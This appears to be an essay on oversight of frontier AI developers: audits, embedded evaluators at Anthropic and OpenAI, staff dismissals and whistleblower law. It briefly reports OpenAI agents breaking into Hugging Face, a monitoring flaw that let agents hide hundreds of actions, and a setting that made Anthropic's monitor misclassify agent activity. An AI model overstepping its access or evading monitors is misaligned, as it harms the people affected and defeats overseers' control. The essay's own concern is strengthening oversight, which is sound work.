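### Four ways to check a developer

Certification tests whether a company runs the kind of security system a standard describes. An audit tests whether the company followed a particular rule, which may come from a law, a contract or its own published framework. External evaluators test a model from their own offices, while embedded evaluators work inside the developer with access close to that of staff.

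| Check | What the checker usually sees | What it can show about a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Policies, interviews and a sample of records within the certified scope | Whether access rules exist and staff followed them in the sampled cases |
| Audit | Records that bear on the rule | Whether permissions match approvals, or whether staff deleted a file on time |
| External evaluation | The model's answers, sometimes its reasoning, and documents the developer sends | Little, apart from signs that the model trained on a test |
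| Embedded evaluation | Internal tools, documents and staff | How people really use the dataset, if the agreement covers it |

Two METR evaluations show how narrow external evaluations can be. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reports that OpenAI provided remote access to the model, to a version without its usual safeguards and to its raw reasoning, along with written answers to questions, but lists no training data. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its summary. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. METR disclosed these conditions, which helps readers judge the results but doesn't make up for the limits on its access.

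### What the EU code requires of both sides

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI code must have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches and finds nobody qualified. The evaluators must have their own security protocols and agree to protect any commercially confidential information they need to see. Developers must give evaluation teams relevant training data and test sets "where appropriate".

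These duties complement each other, since a developer has less reason to withhold a dataset from someone who can keep it safe. But the wording lets the developer decide first whether an evaluator needs the dataset. The developer can argue that a model's answers are enough evidence, and an evaluator who has never seen the dataset will struggle to explain what is missing. The AI Office could overrule the developer, but only if it heard about the refusal.

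### The case for working inside

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), most of them from the think tank GovAI, argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers should start hosting embedded evaluators now. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and food production. The researchers also claim that on-site work can be safer than remote work, because a remote evaluator needs credentials that pass over the internet, whereas an on-site evaluator can use a company laptop in a locked room.

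Outside evaluators' best evidence that insiders find more comes from March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing one setting made the monitoring software misclassify the agents' activity, so people were much less likely to check that activity. METR said that someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would probably not have noticed the flaw.

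Charnock and colleagues discuss three objections. The first is that evaluators may learn trade secrets, including some they overhear. The researchers suggest limiting evaluators to the permissions of staff who do similar work, logging their activity, seating them away from unrelated projects and checking whatever they take out. Evaluators could also agree not to join a competitor for a time, much as some US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. An evaluator bound in this way might pose less risk than an employee who can join a rival immediately.

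Developers may also fear embarrassment and lawsuits. After Capital One's data breach, a US court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant, so a candid evaluation could become evidence against the company that allowed it. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear this risk, because an evaluation that could never reveal wrongdoing would not reassure anyone. They also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before publication. That seems a poor remedy, because developers with the worst findings would have the strongest reason to withdraw.

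The third objection is that evaluators need vetting, equipment and the time of busy engineers, and that few organisations are qualified to do the work. The researchers think the benefits clearly outweigh these burdens, and suggest standard contracts to reduce them.

They want evaluators to work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and take serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board. Their minimum programme covers the monitoring and permissions of internal AI agents, and model alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend). They list the protection of sensitive assets as a later extension, so an evaluator could complete the minimum programme without checking which employees can read users' conversations.

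### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. METR can publish without approval, but Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR can describe these removals in general terms and say whether it thinks they are justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Only evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish.

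Anthropic also told its employees to speak freely to METR, except about a few subjects, including model architectures. METR can still take into account a fact that Anthropic removes from a report, but if staff may not mention the fact, METR may never learn that it matters. As reported, neither the limit on publication nor the limit on conversation settles whether METR can open a training corpus or read users' chats.

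Anthropic compares giving independent researchers employee-level access to the way regulators place resident examiners in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get bigger teams, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. He thinks six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is right that they can't review everything, but a random sample of permissions would show whether a company is following a dataset rule.

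The first major results came on 5 November, from a separate project that had begun before the October agreement. METR had access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

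An earlier review had stricter terms but was published without redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it removed nothing, probably because the reviewers had seen much less. Deeper access gives evaluators better grounds for their conclusions but also more material they can't share, so the right to publish is a poor guide to how much readers will be able to check.

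METR published a view that Anthropic might not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's outside evaluators

OpenAI hosted two short exercises in the summer. In one, two METR employees and a contractor from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating a July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their statement that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. But Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't query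 the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The other exercise was a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. The researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

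OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions. This is worse for readers than the heavily redacted Anthropic assessment, because readers who know that evidence is missing can discount the conclusion.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements for a further phase with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside the company for four months and may publicly explain the limits on their access. They will examine, among other questions, whether training encourages models to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce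 could hardly judge those tests without reading them, so this pilot probably gives outsiders a closer look at evaluation data than the earlier ones did.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The limits on Apollo's access support his argument. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may widen access later.

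### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning, and OpenAI began investigating the leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report, says security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal. The three researchers had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, whom Balesni says the investigators named as the suspected leaker.

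OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns. The company also refers to a breach of trust, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It has said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that Signal wasn't an approved channel but using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI found a "pattern of misconduct" but hasn't published details.

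The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation for their firing. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says a manager told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says that before he sent Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning visible, OpenAI had authorised the contact and he had removed company secrets.

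Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. He had worked on the Hugging Face investigation as a METR contractor, and METR has since hired him.

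Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish for legal or privacy reasons, and the researchers can't rebut accusations that nobody has spelled out to them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputed. That dispute explains why many people distrust the company's account, but it isn't evidence about the current one.

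### What a confidentiality rule should settle in advance

Whoever is right, the case tests whether a confidentiality rule tells employees in advance what they may do. In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, they asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

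The rule first has to specify what is secret. Anthropic's instruction to share everything with METR except a few named subjects is easier to follow than a ban on sharing "sensitive information". It still leaves hard cases, such as a proposal about model design that doesn't mention any particular model. Someone other than the author should check such a document and approve it in writing, which would protect both Balesni and OpenAI if they later disagreed about it.

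The rule needs to authorise a person for a purpose, as need-to-know does for datasets, and not just name approved organisations. Greenblatt, for example, was both an outside campaigner for visible reasoning and a contractor on an authorised investigation. An employee could properly discuss the incident logs with him as a contractor but breach confidentiality by discussing Astra's design with him as a campaigner.

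OpenAI has a legitimate objection to disappearing messages, since it can't investigate a leak if the records are gone. Korbak calls them a basic security practice, and they limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone. A company can require a logged channel for work with evaluators if it says so beforehand and provides a usable one. It should also say when it may ask to inspect a personal phone.

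Wang's account, if accurate, points to a failure of access control. A company that leaves an unwanted permission open for a year has itself created the temptation to misuse it and the risk of accidental use. After any suspected breach, the employee should get the allegation in writing and a chance to respond to someone outside their chain of management. This would slow down urgent cases, but the company can suspend the employee's access immediately and take a week to decide whether to dismiss them.

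### Legal protection for staff who report risks

Some concerns won't reach evaluators through a logged channel, because a frightened employee won't use a channel that managers can read. The law therefore protects some reports that a confidentiality agreement would otherwise forbid.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's frontier-AI rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

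A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a frontier model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. An unsecured folder of users' conversations wouldn't qualify, and a stolen virology dataset might not either, because the definition requires that a frontier model contribute to the harm. Contract workers aren't covered. An employee who reports a suspected breach of privacy law to a government agency can rely on California's general whistleblower law instead. New York's equivalent also protects independent contractors and former employees, and covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

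The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors and job applicants who report breaches of certain EU laws, including data-protection law. From August 2026, the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of its own rules. People who go public are normally protected only if the authorities haven't acted in time or the danger is imminent.

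The European directive covers more people but mainly protects reports of breaches of law. Hardly any law requires developers to guard dangerous biological data, so the directive might not protect a worker who reported that such data was poorly secured. Even a protected employee may have to sue to get a job back, which takes money and time.

None of these laws clearly protects a private conversation with METR, which is neither a public authority nor the employee's lawyer. Employees who speak to embedded evaluators therefore depend mostly on the agreement between the evaluator and the company for protection. That agreement should forbid punishing anyone for answering an evaluator honestly. In a post on X quoted by The Hans India, Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", and an evaluator cannot measure how much employees withhold.

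### Which audits the law requires

According to Charnock and colleagues, Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 law, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. An auditor who checks a framework written mainly about models has little reason to look at datasets. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of risks from their internal use of models, but it doesn't require an audit.

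California's privacy regulations apply more directly to datasets, requiring businesses that handle personal information on a large scale to have yearly cybersecurity audits that cover areas such as access controls, encryption and deletion. An employee may do the audit if they are independent of the work they check. Companies with more than $100 million in revenue must complete their first audit report by April 2028, and smaller ones by 2029 or 2030.

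The GDPR lets European data-protection authorities demand access to personal data and inspect a company's premises without waiting for an annual audit. The AI Act will also let authorities examine the training and test data of high-risk systems once its rules for those systems begin to apply. For general-purpose models, the AI Office can demand documents and access to the model.

OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies also signed a voluntary White House agreement in September 2026 that includes independent evaluations. None of these duties requires an outsider to inspect commissioned tasks, held-out tests or hazardous biological data that contains no personal information. An embedded evaluator could inspect them, but only if the developer agrees.

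### Secrecy against scrutiny

Confidentiality may weaken oversight even if everyone follows the rules. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while they depend on opaque judgements. Readers could trust a pass mark from a settled test without seeing the working, but researchers have no settled test for whether a model might undermine human control, and two experts may interpret the same internal data differently. METR said that much of its redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't tell whether another team would have reached the same estimate.

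Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that publishing what drives the company's speed risks "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers METR worries about. A leak can also damage oversight by making developers less willing to give outsiders access. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to stop working with METR, though OpenAI has since signed a new agreement with METR.

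McCandlish's reply gives a good reason not to publish training methods, but a weak reason to keep them from evaluators, who can learn a secret without passing it to a competitor. Another problem is that Anthropic profits from this secrecy and decides where it applies. A second evaluator with the same access could address both problems by reading the redacted evidence and stating publicly whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusion. This would add a few people to the access list, and the downside would be about as small as the one calculated for six evaluators.

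The argument for redaction is weaker still for most facts about data handling, such as how many people can open Restricted datasets. The evidence METR lost in November is a harder case, because it may help competitors. Its value to them will fall as methods change, so Anthropic could agree to release it after a fixed period, perhaps two years. By then rivals would learn little from it, and other researchers could check METR's estimate.
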